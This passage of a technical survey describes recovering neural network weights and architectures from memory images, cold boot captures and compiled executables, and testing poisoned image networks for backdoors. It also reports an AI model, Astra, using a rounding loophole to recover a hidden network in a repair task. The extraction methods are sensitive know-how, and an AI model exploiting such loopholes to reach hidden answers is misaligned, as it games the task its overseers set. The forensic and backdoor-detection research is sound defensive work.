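where $p_i$ is the share of cases in which value $i$ occurs. An 8-bit field that takes all 256 values equally often has an entropy of 8 bits, and one that never changes has an entropy of zero. Zhang, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *70% Size, 100% Accuracy*, measured the exponents of bfloat16 weights in several language models and got about 2.6 bits. Only around 40 of the 256 possible exponents occurred at all, while the sign and fraction bits were close to random. According to *ZipServ* (2026), the three commonest exponents account for over 67% of weights. *To Compress or Not?* (2025) finds entropies of about 2 to 3 bits in image-generating models as well. Hershcovitch and colleagues suggest a simple reason, which is that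 weights start out between -1 and 1 and training seldom pushes them far outside.

Encrypted or well-compressed data would score close to 8 bits, so a long stretch near 2.6 bits is good evidence of bfloat16 numbers, but much weaker evidence that those numbers are weights. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared weights with activations from the same model and with random numbers from a bell curve in *LCT*. Bravo, Horváth and colleagues (2026) measured additional models in *NeuralZip*.

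| Data in bfloat16 | Exponent entropy, in bits | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, several models | 2.69–3.35 | Bravo and colleagues |
| Weights, Nemotron-H-8B | 2.58–2.70 | Zhu and colleagues |
| Activations, Nemotron-H-8B | 0.63–3.91 | Zhu and colleagues |
| Random bell-curve numbers | 2.545 | Zhu and colleagues |

The weights score almost the same as noise. Multiplying every number by the same constant mostly just shifts the exponents, so bell-shaped data scores about 2.5 whatever its scale or origin. A very low score is more informative. The 0.63 came from activations after a variant of ReLU, and 93% of those activations were exactly zero.

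Entropy also depends little on the order of the weights or the shape of the tensors. When Hershcovitch and colleagues shuffled a model's weights at random, the compression ratio changed by no more than 0.05%. Bravo and colleagues did find slight regularities between neighboring exponents, which saved between 0.007 and 0.235 bits per exponent when they encoded exponents in pairs. They also found that the mix of exponents varies from one part of a model to another. A sudden change in the mix might mark the edge of a tensor, but many of the chunks they compared had nearly identical mixes, so many edges would not show up this way.

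A second memory image, taken a little later, helps more because weights normally stay fixed while a model serves users, whereas activations keep changing. *gKSM* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference to save memory when several models share a GPU. Its system repeatedly computes a short fingerprint of each 2-megabyte page of changeable GPU memory and treats a page as stable if its fingerprint stays the same for several scans. But stable pages aren't always weights. In a test with two copies of the model Qwen3-8B, the system found 24.4 gigabytes of duplicate data, including about 8 gigabytes of cached tokens and other working data that had stopped changing.

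Leftover weights are even harder to identify. Freeing memory doesn't erase it, so a discarded tensor can remain until something overwrites it, as Oygenblik and colleagues note. If a server has recently switched to a new version of a model, the old version's weights may still be in memory. They have the right statistics and shape, and nothing in the buffer shows that the server has stopped using them.

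### Complications in large deployments

Large models often run in quantized form, with several weights sharing a scaling factor that the software may keep in a separate buffer. Suppose the toy network's first layer is stored as the integers 1, -1, -1 and 1, with one scaling factor per row. If both factors are 1, the network computes the absolute difference as before. With the same integers but factors of 1 and 3, (5, 2) still gives 3, but (2, 7) gives 15 instead of 5. The entropy test doesn't apply to integers because they have no exponent bits.

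Compression can also defeat the test. Zhang and colleagues' method compresses the exponents, stores them in GPU memory separately from the signs and fractions, and rebuilds the ordinary weights only when the GPU needs them. A memory image of a server using this method would contain very few weights in standard bfloat16, whenever it was taken.

A model too big for one GPU is split across several, commonly by giving each GPU a slice of every matrix. If two GPUs share the toy network, one might hold [1, -1] and an output weight of 1, and the other [-1, 1] and an output weight of 1. They add their results at the end. A memory image of the first GPU alone looks like a complete network that outputs 3 for (5, 2) and 0 for (2, 7). Splitting a 4,096-by-16,384 matrix eight ways gives each GPU about 8.4 million weights, which could be a 4,096-by-2,048 slice or a 512-by-16,384 one.

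Then there is the key-value cache, which can take up much of the remaining memory. As Gordic describes, vLLM divides it into blocks, each with room for 16 tokens by default. A prompt of 17 tokens needs two blocks, and they need not be next to each other. A separate table lists which blocks belong to which request. For a layer with 8 heads of 128 numbers each, a block in bfloat16 takes

$$2\times16\times8\times128\times2=65{,}536\text{ bytes}$$

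where the first 2 is for the two kinds of cached result (keys and values) and the last is for the bytes per number. Someone who knows the model can therefore predict the size of the blocks, but without the table they are loose pages from many conversations. Some belong to more than one, because vLLM lets requests with the same opening text share blocks. When a request ends, its blocks go back into the pool with their contents intact, in case a later request can use them. Ordinary buffers get reused as well. Jain and colleagues point out that PyTorch holds on to GPU memory and may use the same physical page for different tensors, requests or even users, so adjacent bytes can come from different moments.

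### Clues from repetition and from public models

Size makes some things easier, because large models repeat themselves. Take a plain transformer with a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide, four square matrices in each attention block, and 16,384 neurons in each MLP. If $d$ is the width, the attention block has $4d^2$ weights and the MLP has $8d^2$, which comes to

$$12d^2=12\times4{,}096^2=201{,}326{,}592$$

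If the same sequence of patterns recurs every 201,326,592 numbers, an inspector who assumes that each layer has 12 times the width squared in weights can divide by 12 and take the square root to get a width of 4,096. Many current models have a different ratio, and small extra tensors or gaps would change the count, but an inspector can try a list of known designs fairly quickly.

Similarities between rows can help reveal a matrix's shape. *Train-by-Reconnect* (2020) observes that the weights feeding different neurons in the same layer have very similar distributions, and Zhu and colleagues note that the numbers in a row or column may be strongly correlated. For instance, if one input matters more than the others, its weights may be larger in every row. The peak would then recur once per row and form a visible column when the numbers are laid out at the right width. A matrix of independent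 random numbers has no such pattern, so every possible shape fits it equally well.

Rounding can also leave traces. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026) explains that, with one common way of choosing starting weights, any weight that training never changes stays on an evenly spaced grid. The spacing is $2b/2^{24}$, where $b$ is 1 divided by the square root of the number of inputs to each unit. For 4,096 inputs the spacing is $2^{-29}$, so anyone who found the grid could calculate the row length from it. The paper also describes a task in which the AI model Astra received proposed repairs to a network, stored in a finer number format than the hidden healthy version. In 61 of 110 cases, Astra used the difference in rounding to recover the healthy network from the proposals.

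A match with a public model is the best clue, because the published files and code then supply the names, shapes, order and operations together. Gao and colleagues found that fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B (copies trained further) shared between 15.2% and 81.6% of their memory with the original, and they report that weights stay largely identical across serving engines. A fine-tuned model that differs slightly everywhere may have no exact matches, but simple statistics can still identify its family. *GPUBreach* (2026) matched weights to one of four model families using only each layer's average, spread and share of zeros, with similarity scores above 0.99 within a family. Such a score identifies only the family, since an ordinary fine-tuned model and one with a hidden backdoor could both get it. If someone has only shuffled the units in a layer, *Find the Lady* (2023) shows that comparing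 rows with a reference copy can restore their order.

### Which unknowns yield to effort

With enough effort, an analyst can mostly recover the number format, tensor boundaries, shapes and layer order of a large trained model stored in an ordinary format. There are many possibilities, but a wrong guess usually produces strange values, breaks a repeating pattern, or makes the model output nonsense. Recovery is less certain for small or untidy buffers, because they contain little to check a guess against.

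Further analysis of the same bytes won't reveal operations that have no weights, how a matrix is split into heads, scaling factors or slices stored elsewhere, or whether a buffer was still in use. Determining these requires evidence from outside the weights, such as the program's instructions, its records in main memory, or examples of the model's inputs and outputs.

Example inputs and outputs help, but they may not be enough to determine what the network computes. Suppose an inspector has the toy network's six weights and knows that (5, 2) gives 3 and (2, 7) gives 5. These examples rule out the version without a ReLU, which would give 0 both times, but not a version with ReLU6, a variant used in some image networks that also caps values at 6. The ReLU and ReLU6 versions differ only when the inputs are more than 6 apart. For (10, 2), the ReLU version gives 8 and the ReLU6 version gives 6.

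## Rebuilding a model from a memory image

A program that runs a neural network has to keep records of its tensors to use them. An inspector who finds these records in main memory can avoid most of the guesswork involved in working from the weights alone. *AI Psychiatry*, by Oygenblik and colleagues, describes a tool called AiP that searches for these records automatically, uses them to locate and extract the weights from GPU memory, and loads the result into a new program as a working model.

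### Records in main memory, values on the GPU

PyTorch and TensorFlow let programmers choose whether a tensor sits in main memory or on the GPU, and both frameworks keep track of it from the CPU's side either way. The GPU itself holds only the bare floats, while the names, shapes and addresses are all in main memory. For the toy network, simplified records might look like this:

| Name | Shape | Format | Device | Address |
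|---|---|---|---|---|
| layer1.weight | 2 by 2 | 32-bit float | GPU | 0x7F00 |
| layer2.weight | 1 by 2 | 32-bit float | GPU | 0x7F10 |

The addresses are in hexadecimal and are 16 bytes apart. Four 32-bit numbers take up exactly 16 bytes, so the first tensor ends where the second begins. These two lines specify the number format, the boundary and both shapes, which could not be determined from the 24 bytes of weights alone.

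The records are not enough by themselves either, because they contain the weights' addresses but not the weights. An investigator therefore needs copies of both memories, unless the model runs entirely on the CPU.

### From a list of processes to a working model

Oygenblik and colleagues copied main memory with LiME, a module that an investigator loads into the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), and GPU memory with NVIDIA's debugger, CUDA-GDB. When a process first communicates with the GPU, NVIDIA's software creates a pipe, a channel for passing data between programs. Writing to this pipe stops the process and saves the contents of GPU memory. Because the pipe is created when the process starts, an investigator who arrives after an accident may be unable to add one.

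AiP begins its search in the kernel, which keeps a linked list of running processes. Each entry gives the address of the next, and AiP follows the list until it reaches the Python process. A table of symbols inside that process gives the address of *_PyRuntime*, a structure that leads to Python's garbage collector. The garbage collector keeps track of objects so that it can free those the program no longer uses, and AiP uses these records to find the program's objects. In the team's tests, AiP recovered between 2,460 and 390,855 Python objects per model.

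One of these objects is the model. The name of its type, such as "ResNet", often identifies it, and AiP confirms this by examining the object's parts. The model object is the root of a tree, with layers as branches and tensors as leaves. AiP goes through the tree level by level and records every tensor's name, shape and number of elements.

The Python objects do not usually contain the weights, so AiP next has to find the lower-level records that contain their addresses. In a network that classifies traffic signs, the record for the first layer starts with an object that contains the layer's type, a convolution. That object points to a second one with the shape, 3 by 3 by 3 by 32, and the second points to a third with an address on the GPU.

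In PyTorch, AiP can follow pointers from the model to these records. In TensorFlow, the chain of pointers ends before it reaches them, so AiP has to search the process's memory for records that match the names and shapes it has already collected. For the traffic-sign layer, it found three candidates, only one of which had the right shape.

A record with the right shape may still belong to a tensor that the program has discarded. Each record has a reference count, the number of places in the program that still use it. AiP rejects any record whose count is zero or whose pointers are invalid.

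An address on the GPU lies outside the process's main memory. AiP therefore checks which device the record lists, finds the address in the GPU image, and reads as many floats as the shape requires, which is 864 for the traffic-sign layer.

Pointers from the memory image don't work in a new process, because operating systems place a program's data at random addresses each time it starts, as a defense against attacks. AiP therefore copies the weights into arrays from NumPy, a Python library that both PyTorch and TensorFlow can read. It checks that each array holds the right number of values for its layer, uses PyTorch or TensorFlow to convert the arrays into tensors, and loads the tensors into an empty model with the same layers. AiP can also recover an input that was in memory, such as the pixels of a traffic sign, which shows the investigator what format the rebuilt model expects.

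### Results on 30 models

Oygenblik and colleagues tested AiP on five network designs, each in three versions of PyTorch and three of TensorFlow. Four of the designs classify images, and the fifth classifies movie reviews as positive or negative. AiP found every layer and every weight in all 30 models.

| | PyTorch | TensorFlow |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 15 | 15 |
| Weights per model | 0.9–60.3 million | 2.8–94.6 million |
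| Stale or corrupt tensors discarded, per model | 0 | 8–849 |
| Recovery time, in seconds | 74–648 | 1,046–21,307 |

TensorFlow models took longer to recover mainly because the links between the model and its tensors were broken. VGG16, an image network, took 95 seconds to recover in PyTorch 1.10 and more than four hours in TensorFlow 2.3. Model size made much less difference. In TensorFlow 2.3, the review network, with 2.8 million weights, took slightly longer than an image network with 94.6 million.

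The perfect score counts the layers and weights that AiP found. To check that the values were right, the team ran the models on test data before and after recovery, and the accuracy matched to a tenth of a percentage point for each model. This test is less strict than comparing the weights byte by byte, but a tensor with the wrong values or in the wrong place would very probably have lowered the accuracy.

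In their guide to reproducing the results, Oygenblik and colleagues say they published AiP's code but not the original memory images, partly because of the images' size. They provide sample images for two models, so anyone who wants to check the rest has to train those models again and make new memory images.

### Models that keep learning

If a model never changes after release, the developer's file may be all an investigator needs. AiP is more useful for models that keep learning, because the original file soon goes out of date. Oygenblik and colleagues give the example of Apple's Face ID, which takes new pictures of users who have entered the correct PIN and retrains on them.

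To imitate an attack on such a model, the team trained two image networks continuously and copied the memory every five minutes, ten times for each network. Before the fifth copy, they began adding poisoned pictures to the training data. These pictures contained a *trigger*, a visual mark meant to make the network give a wrong answer chosen by the attacker. A network that responds to a trigger this way has a *backdoor*.

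In the first four copies the trigger almost never worked. In the fifth it worked 97.9% of the time in one network and every time in the other, while accuracy on ordinary pictures hardly changed. The team went back to clean training data for the last two copies, but the backdoors remained. Each recovered model matched the running one in accuracy and in its response to the trigger. The original file contained no backdoor, so an auditor who examined only that file would not have found one.

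### Looking for backdoors from inside and outside

An investigator could also test the running model through its inputs and outputs, without examining its memory. The team compared the two approaches using a made-up accident: a self-driving car that keeps learning on the road misreads a sign and crashes. They trained networks on traffic signs and poisoned some of the networks so that a trigger would make them classify any sign as a speed limit. They used four kinds of trigger, including a patch and a watermark, and poisoned 6%, 10% or 16% of the new pictures.

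For the white-box test, they recovered each network with AiP and ran Neural Cleanse, an existing method. For each type of sign, it searches for the smallest alteration that makes the network classify any picture as that sign. A backdoor provides a shortcut, so the alteration for the attacker's chosen sign should be unusually small. The search uses gradients, so it needs the network's internals. The black-box test used a method called AEVA, which needs only the network's outputs.

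Neural Cleanse flagged the speed-limit sign in every poisoned network and nothing in the clean ones. It also raised four false alarms, each for a second category in a poisoned network. The team could dismiss these because the alteration for the speed-limit sign was much smaller. AEVA found no backdoors. Its highest score was 2.57, below the threshold of 4 for reporting one.

AEVA was also far slower, taking 41 to 58 hours per network, while Neural Cleanse took about an hour and a half. Even with the slowest recovery in the 30-model test, which took just under six hours, the white-box route would have been much faster.

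The comparison involves only one method of each kind, on fairly small image networks, so a better black-box method might do well on the same task. Some of the backdoors were also very weak. In one network the trigger worked only 1.3% of the time, yet Neural Cleanse still flagged the right sign, which suggests the poisoned pictures had left a trace in the weights. An attacker would have had little use for that backdoor. The experiment does establish that a model recovered from memory is good enough for a test that needs gradients.

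### Layers with custom code

AiP recovers the name of each layer's type, but not the code that defines what the layer computes. Suppose the toy network's programmer had replaced ReLU with a custom layer called "Clip". AiP could report that the network contains a Clip layer with no weights, but not whether Clip caps values at 6, as ReLU6 does.

This is common in practice, because developers often adapt a public model by adding layers of their own. Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Zen*, present a second tool, Zen, that recovers the code as well. They divide a model into a *mathematical representation* and a *programmatic representation*:

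$$MR=(T,W,B,L,G),\qquad PR=(C,F,R)$$

The mathematical part consists of the tensors $T$, weights $W$, biases $B$, layer types $L$, and the graph $G$ that connects the layers. The programmatic part consists of the classes $C$ (a class is a template for a kind of object, such as a layer), the functions $F$, and the data structures $R$. A mapping between the two links each layer to the code that runs it. For the altered toy network, it would link the name "Clip" to the function that does the clipping.

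Python translates source code into *bytecode*, a list of simple instructions, before running it. Zen searches for the bytecode because the source code is not normally in memory. It lists all the code in the process, keeps whatever refers to the layer types in the recovered graph, and adds any functions this code calls.

The paper's main example is a drone vision model with 230 tensors, 34 layers and 9.3 million weights. The process contained 59,054 functions, most of them from general-purpose libraries, and Zen narrowed these down to the 342 that belonged to the model.

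Even with the right functions, the model will not run without suitable versions of the libraries it depends on, which a memory image does not fully reveal. Zen works around this by looking for a public model that the unknown one was probably based on. It compares the design and code with a collection of known models and gives each a similarity score of up to 1. The drone model scored 0.94 against YoloV5, a public model that detects objects in pictures.

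An investigator can then download YoloV5 in a working setup, and Zen changes it to match the drone's version. Zen added nine classes and eight functions and altered three other functions. The rebuilt model scored the same as the original on a standard measure of detection. The team could then attack it with slightly altered pictures, which fooled it 82.3% of the time.

### Zen's results, including Llama 3

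Oygenblik and colleagues tested Zen on seven public base models and 14 customized versions of them. Zen matched all 21 to the correct base and got them running again. For comparison, the team tried to convert the models to ONNX, which needs a definition for every nonstandard operation. The conversion failed for 13 of the 14 customized models. The one that converted had a new training method but almost unchanged model code.

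The largest test model was Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion weights, about 85 times as many as the largest in AiP's test. The evidence is weaker for the Llama models than for the image models, whose scores were identical before and after recovery. The team read the Llama models' output for 100 samples of text and judged whether it was reasonable and suited the context. A slightly damaged model could pass that check, though a badly broken one would fail.

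Zen matched all 21 models correctly, but the right answer was always one of the seven families in its library. Seven of the models were in the library themselves, and the other 14 each had their base there. The paper does not test a model whose base is missing from the library.

A match also doesn't show that one model was trained from another, because Zen doesn't compare the values of the weights. Zen matched Llama 3 to Llama 2, an earlier model with 6.7 billion weights, because their designs were almost identical (0.99) and their code was fairly similar (0.62). Shared weights would be much better evidence that someone had fine-tuned one model to make the other.

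Similar code can itself be useful evidence, for example in a dispute over software licenses. The team treated YoloV10, a legitimate extension of YoloV8, as a suspected copy. The similarity score was only 0.34 for the two designs but 0.92 for their code, and the memory image still contained the names of software modules from YoloV8's developer.

### An architecture stored as text

Sometimes an inspector doesn't have to reconstruct the architecture. In the 2021 DeepFreeze experiment, Won and colleagues recovered image networks from a Raspberry Pi, a small computer that ran them with an Intel accelerator. Intel's software stores a model as two files, one containing the weights in order and the other describing every layer and the connections between them in readable text. For the toy network, the second file would list the ReLU.

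Both files were in the Pi's main memory. Encrypting them on disk made no difference, because the software has to decrypt them before it can load the model.

The team used a *cold boot attack*, which works because very cold memory keeps its contents for a while without power. They chilled the memory to −30 °C with an air duster, swapped the Pi's storage card for their own, and restarted it with software that copied what remained in memory. They put the cost at under $10.

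A few bits fade even at that temperature. The team easily fixed errors in the text with a syntax checker and a dictionary, and recovered the architecture in all 100 attempts on each of six models.

Damaged weights are harder to repair. The number 0.5 has an exponent of 126, which is 01111110 in binary. If the second digit fades to 0, the exponent becomes 62 and the weight becomes

$$2^{62-127}=2^{-65}\approx2.7\times10^{-20}$$

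Won and colleagues assumed that any weight this close to zero was an error and doubled it until it passed 0.00001. This one would end up at about 0.000015, a believable weight but far from 0.5. Despite such mistakes, accuracy fell by at most 0.5% of its original value at an error rate of 0.04%. At the higher error rates of earlier cold boot attacks, it fell by as much as 70%. Temperature is critical, since only 62% of the data survived at −10 °C.

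DeepFreeze had an easier task than AiP in one important respect, because Intel's software left a complete description of the network in memory, while PyTorch and TensorFlow spread the same information over thousands of linked objects.

### Copying memory while it changes

AiP and Zen both need a complete and undamaged copy of main memory, which is hard to get from a running computer. LiME copies one 4-kilobyte page at a time, from the lowest address to the highest, while other programs keep running. If a record is near the start of memory and its data is near the end, LiME may copy them minutes apart, and the program may change the data in between.

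*A Comprehensive Quantification of Inconsistencies in Memory Dumps* (Oliveri and Balzarotti, 2025) measured how common this is. The study recorded virtual machines (computers simulated in software) with 4 gigabytes of memory, then replayed the recordings to see every change the kernel made while a tool was copying the memory. On idle machines, the problem affected up to 14.6% of the kernel's pointers in Linux and 26.7% in Windows. These are upper limits for the machines tested, because some of the values counted only looked like pointers. Machines with more memory could have a higher rate.

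Copying also disturbs the memory. While LiME was copying the memory of one 4-gigabyte machine, the kernel wrote to 573,861 different pages, more than half of them all. On a 1-gigabyte machine, the kernel wrote to about 249,000 pages when LiME saved the copy to disk in the ordinary way, but to only 488 when LiME sent the copy over a network.

The most serious errors for AiP would be in the *page tables*, which translate a program's addresses into physical locations. A damaged page table can hide part of the Python process or mix in pages from another program.

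AiP nevertheless worked on every image in its tests, all of which the team made with LiME. One likely reason is that a model's records rarely change once it has loaded. Another is that copying the GPU's memory stops the process, so the weights all come from the same moment. On a busy language-model server, the key-value cache and the table that organizes it change constantly, so copies of the two could easily be inconsistent. An operator who runs the model in a virtual machine can avoid much of this problem by pausing the machine during the copy. A cold boot attack also captures memory at a single moment, but some bits fade.

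### Encrypted memory and unfamiliar software

Encryption is harder to get around when the hardware applies it to memory itself. Some processors have secure enclaves, protected regions that ordinary copying tools cannot read. Oygenblik and colleagues note that AiP would still work on a copy of an enclave's contents, but someone would first have to obtain that copy. Intel recommended enclaves as a defense when Won and colleagues reported their attack.

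Both Georgia Tech papers argue that a developer who renamed layers to confuse the tools would achieve little, because PyTorch and TensorFlow still need correct shapes and pointers to run the model. Rewriting the framework or the GPU software could defeat the tools, but would take a great deal of work. These claims are plausible, though neither paper tests them on a deliberately disguised model.

Ordinary software updates can also cause problems, because they may rearrange the structures a tool relies on. *Exploring Runtime Evolution in Android* (2025), a study of memory forensics, cites earlier research on how differences between Windows kernels affect the accuracy of results. AiP needs a profile of the Linux system it is examining, and each new framework version required three to five extra definitions. The newest PyTorch version in its test was 1.11, from 2022.

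Neither AiP's test nor Zen's includes a serving engine such as vLLM, a quantized model, or a model split across several GPUs, all of which are common for large language models. Each would require the tools to find additional information, such as a quantized model's scaling factors or the location of a split model's other slices. There is no obvious reason the tools couldn't find this information, but the published results don't show that they can.

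Tools that search Python's garbage collector don't work on many phone apps that run language models, because these apps use llama.cpp, an engine written mainly in C++. Xu, Oygenblik and colleagues built a separate tool for these apps, called ORISA, which they describe in *Recovering and Rehosting Mobile Local LLM Conversations and Contexts via Memory Forensics*. In tests on ten Android apps, ORISA recovered every token in a conversation's active context after the user had deleted the chat, because the app had cleared its pointers to the data but left the data in memory.

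ORISA takes the weights from the model file on the phone instead of rebuilding them from memory. It identifies the right file by comparing details in memory, such as the number of layers and the type of quantization, with those in each file. This is much simpler than AiP's method, but two fine-tuned versions of the same model could match on all these details and still have different weights.

Zen's designers think their method could extend to programs written in C++, but they have not built that version. Deep learning compilers pose another problem because the programs they produce may contain only machine code, with no model object.

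## Recovering a network from compiled machine code

A deep learning compiler uses the computation graph to generate code and does not need to keep the graph afterwards. The compiled program consists of machine-code functions, the weights they read, and instructions that call the functions in order.

Ghidra, a general-purpose *decompiler*, turns such a program into approximate C code made up of long nested loops of multiplications and additions, with no sign that a given loop is a convolution. Researchers have therefore built specialized decompilers that try to recover the operations, connections and weights from DNN executables.

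### What the compiler removes and rearranges

Compilation usually removes the layer names. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Decompiling x86 Deep Neural Network Executables*, counted the functions in compiled versions of ResNet18, an image network with 69 operations. They found an average of 281 when the compiler TVM ran without optimization, 204 with full optimization, and 39 with Glow, a compiler from Facebook. Some functions only handle supporting tasks, such as managing memory, so an inspector can't assume that each one is part of the network.

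Fusion removes the boundaries between operations. If one function contains both the toy network's first multiplication and its ReLU, an inspector could label it "multiply" and miss the ReLU. In optimized TVM programs, one function may contain a convolution, several additions or multiplications, and an *activation function* (a nonlinear step such as ReLU).

The weights don't show whether the toy network has a ReLU or whether it caps values at 6. An inspector can find out from the machine code, because a program that applies ReLU needs instructions that replace negative numbers with zero.

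Compilers also change the order of the weights. A processor can multiply four or eight numbers with one instruction if they are next to each other in memory, so TVM and Glow may regroup a convolution's weights into small blocks. In PyTorch's order, a convolution with $O$ filters, $I$ input channels and $K$-by-$K$ patches has the shape on the left below. The compiler may store it in the shape on the right, where $A$ is the block size:

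$$[O,\;I,\;K,\;K]\;\rightarrow\;[O/A,\;I,\;K,\;K,\;A]$$

With blocks of eight, the 864-weight layer from the traffic-sign network changes shape from 32 by 3 by 3 by 3 to 4 by 3 by 3 by 3 by 8. The first filter's 27 weights move from positions 0 to 26 to positions 0, 8, 16 and so on up to 208. TVM sometimes splits the input channels into blocks as well.

No tool can reverse compilation with certainty. *SoK* (Kohli, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a survey of source-code recovery with language models, describes compilation as many-to-one, meaning that different source programs can compile to the same machine code. This matters less for a network than for most software, because an inspector usually wants a model that computes the same thing and doesn't need the developer's original file.

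### Three steps back to a model

The inspector first works out which operation each function performs. TVM makes this easier because its functions begin by checking the shapes of their inputs and outputs. In an example from *NeuroDeX* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025), the opening instructions compare one tensor's dimensions with 1, 28, 28, 28 and 4, and another's with 1, 112, 28 and 28. Both tensors hold 87,808 numbers, and 28 groups of 4 channels make 112 channels, so the function only converts a regrouped tensor back to the standard order.

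Shapes alone don't distinguish every operation. When they don't, Li and colleagues' tool, NeuroDeX, gives Ghidra's approximate C code to a language model and asks it to choose from a short list of operations. For fused functions, NeuroDeX also runs the program and follows each extra input to the first multiplication or addition that uses it.

The next step is to recover each operation's settings. A convolution has a *stride* $S$, which is how far the patch moves each time, and *padding* $P$, which is how many rows of zeros surround the picture. If the input is $I$ values wide and the patch is $K$ wide, the output width is

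$$O=\left\lfloor\frac{I+2P-K}{S}\right\rfloor+1$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. Suppose the input is 224 wide, the output 112 and the patch 7. A stride of 1 would need negative padding. With a stride of 2, padding of 0, 1, 2 and 3 gives widths of 109, 110, 111 and 112, so the padding is 3. NeuroDeX finds the settings by trying small values in this way.

Finding the patch size of a pooling function requires other clues. A function that averages patches of 49 numbers multiplies by 1/49, so the constant 0.020408 in the code points to a 7-by-7 patch. A function that takes the maximum of each patch has no such constant, so NeuroDeX records the function's actual input and output, then simulates different patch sizes until one reproduces the output.

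Finally, the inspector runs the program and records where each function reads and writes. For the toy network, the record might look like this:

| Function called | Reads input at | Reads weights at | Writes output at |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0x1000 | 0x5000 | 0x2000 |
| B | 0x2000 | 0x5010 | 0x3000 |

Function B reads from the address where A has just written, so A feeds into B. The inspector also needs to know the order of the calls, because compilers often reuse the same memory for different activations. Function A reads 16 bytes of weights, or four 32-bit numbers. It has two inputs and two outputs, so the weights form a 2-by-2 tensor. After copying the weights and undoing any regrouping, the inspector can rewrite the network in PyTorch.

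A memory image alone is enough for this step only if it contains the whole program in a form the inspector can run again.

### Why one input can be enough

Most software takes different paths for different inputs. A tax program may have a function that runs only for people with foreign income, so a test without foreign income would never reach it. In a typical image network, however, every picture goes through the same functions in the same order. ReLU may turn a value into zero, but the next function still processes the zero. A single picture in the right format, even a meaningless one, is therefore enough to make the program use every function and every weight, as Liu and colleagues explain.

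A blank picture might still be a poor choice. If all its numbers are identical, every patch has the same maximum whatever its size, so simulating a pooling step on the picture could fail to reveal the right patch size. Random noise would avoid this problem.

One input isn't enough to recover a network that sends different inputs to different parts. Many large language models are *mixture-of-experts* models, in which a small router chooses a few parallel MLPs, called experts, for each token. If a layer has 128 experts and uses 8 per token, an inspector who copied only the weights that the program read for one token would miss the other 120 experts. A longer text would reach more experts, but it might still miss one that the router picks only for unusual material. If the program keeps a layer's experts in one large tensor and the code reveals the tensor's full size, the inspector could copy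 them all. The published tests of these decompilers don't include a mixture-of-experts model.

Even a picture that reaches every weight won't set off a backdoor unless it contains the trigger.

### Early decompilers

*DnD*, which Wu, Kim and colleagues published in 2022, was the first of these tools to work across different types of processor. It uses *symbolic execution*, which runs code on symbols instead of numbers and produces a formula. For the toy network's first function, one output's formula would be something like $\max(0,\,w_1x_1+w_2x_2)$. DnD compares each formula with templates of known operations. To save time, it analyzes only one pass through each loop, since the other passes do the same calculation on different numbers. It recovered three small image networks compiled by TVM and Glow for three types of processor. When its designers recompiled the recovered networks, the new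 programs classified samples exactly as the originals did.

Liu and colleagues' tool, BTD ("Bin to DNN"), handles larger networks and more compiler optimizations, but only on x86 processors, the type in most PCs. A small neural network recognizes operations from the names of the machine instructions, and symbolic execution then recovers the dimensions. A full record of a single convolution can take hundreds of gigabytes, so BTD keeps only the instructions that contribute to an output. It produced correct models from 59 of 65 executables, and Liu and colleagues say experienced users could quickly fix three of the other six.

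A layout change caused one of BTD's failures. The tool correctly undid the regrouping in 33 of 34 optimized convolutions, but TVM had arranged the remaining one in an unexpected order, so BTD put about 73,000 weights in the wrong places. None of its automatic checks detected the error. The team found it by comparing the rebuilt network's outputs with those of the original program.

DnD and BTD rely on the compiler generating separate code for each operation. Many small devices instead use an interpreter, a general program that reads the network from a data file and calls the same convolution function for every convolution. The file may be in a secret format, and a special chip that the inspector can't observe may run some of the computation.

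In *NeuroScope*, Wu, Zou and colleagues (2025) identify each operation from its inputs and outputs instead of reading its code. For example, many zeros in the output suggest a ReLU. They trained neural networks on 1.2 million artificial input-output pairs covering 12 operations. They tested the tool on six combinations of four models and two devices, and it recovered the exact architecture in 92% to 100% of attempts, depending on the combination. Every error came from confusing average pooling with maximum pooling.

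NeuroScope recovers the architecture but not the weights, and it doesn't support transformer blocks. It also has to make the device run the network on its ordinary processor. Most software for such devices allows this, but Wu and colleagues note that NVIDIA's TensorRT does not.

### NeuroDeX and its 96 executables

Li and colleagues tested NeuroDeX on 96 executables made from 12 models, the largest with 138 million weights. The executables came from several versions of the compilers TVM and Glow, with and without optimization. Some were built for ARM processors, the type used in most phones, and eight were quantized.

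NeuroDeX recognized 99.22% of operations in TVM programs and 97.62% in Glow programs. These rates are high, but a single mistake can ruin the recovered model. If errors occurred at random, a network with 69 operations would have only about a 58% chance of having every operation recognized correctly at the TVM rate.

Fixing the errors is therefore an important part of the method. In 36.2% of the errors, the compiler had split one operation across several functions, which NeuroDeX can detect from known patterns. Another 13.8% involved the wrong activation function, which NeuroDeX finds by comparing intermediate values in the rebuilt model with those in the running program. The remaining 50% varied and usually made the rebuilt model crash, after which a person had to check the code by hand.

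After these repairs, the rebuilt models without quantization were nearly identical to the originals. Li and colleagues usually checked 500 inputs per model and required the predicted label and confidence scores to match, apart from negligible rounding. The one notable exception was an image network compiled by Glow. Its rebuilt version matched the original model but differed slightly from the executable, mainly because compilation had reduced the network's numerical precision.

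An inspector can do the same comparison without the original model by running the executable. This check is necessary for any tool that relies on a language model. Kohli and colleagues warn that such models can write code that looks flawless but subtly changes what the program does.

The choice of language model matters more than Li and colleagues suggest. They mainly used GPT-4o, and GPT-4.1 did about as well on the three networks where they compared the two. A smaller model, GPT-4o mini, recognized only 31% to 37% of the operations in Glow programs. Much stronger models are available now, so this step has probably become easier.

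Li and colleagues also criticize BTD's evaluation. They found that 57.9% of its TVM training data and 18.3% of its Glow training data also appeared in the test data. Liu and colleagues had kept the test networks out of the training set, but different networks often contain the same standard layers, which may compile to identical functions. When Li and colleagues removed the overlap and retrained BTD, its average accuracy at recognizing operations fell to between 55% and 80%, depending on the compiler and settings. Accuracy also dropped when they trained BTD on one compiler version and tested it on another.

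This is a serious problem for an inspector who doesn't know which compiler the developer used or who faces an unfamiliar design. But it affects only the recognition step. Once Li and colleagues corrected the mislabeled operations, BTD recovered all the networks perfectly, though it took about 3 to 13 times as long as NeuroDeX.

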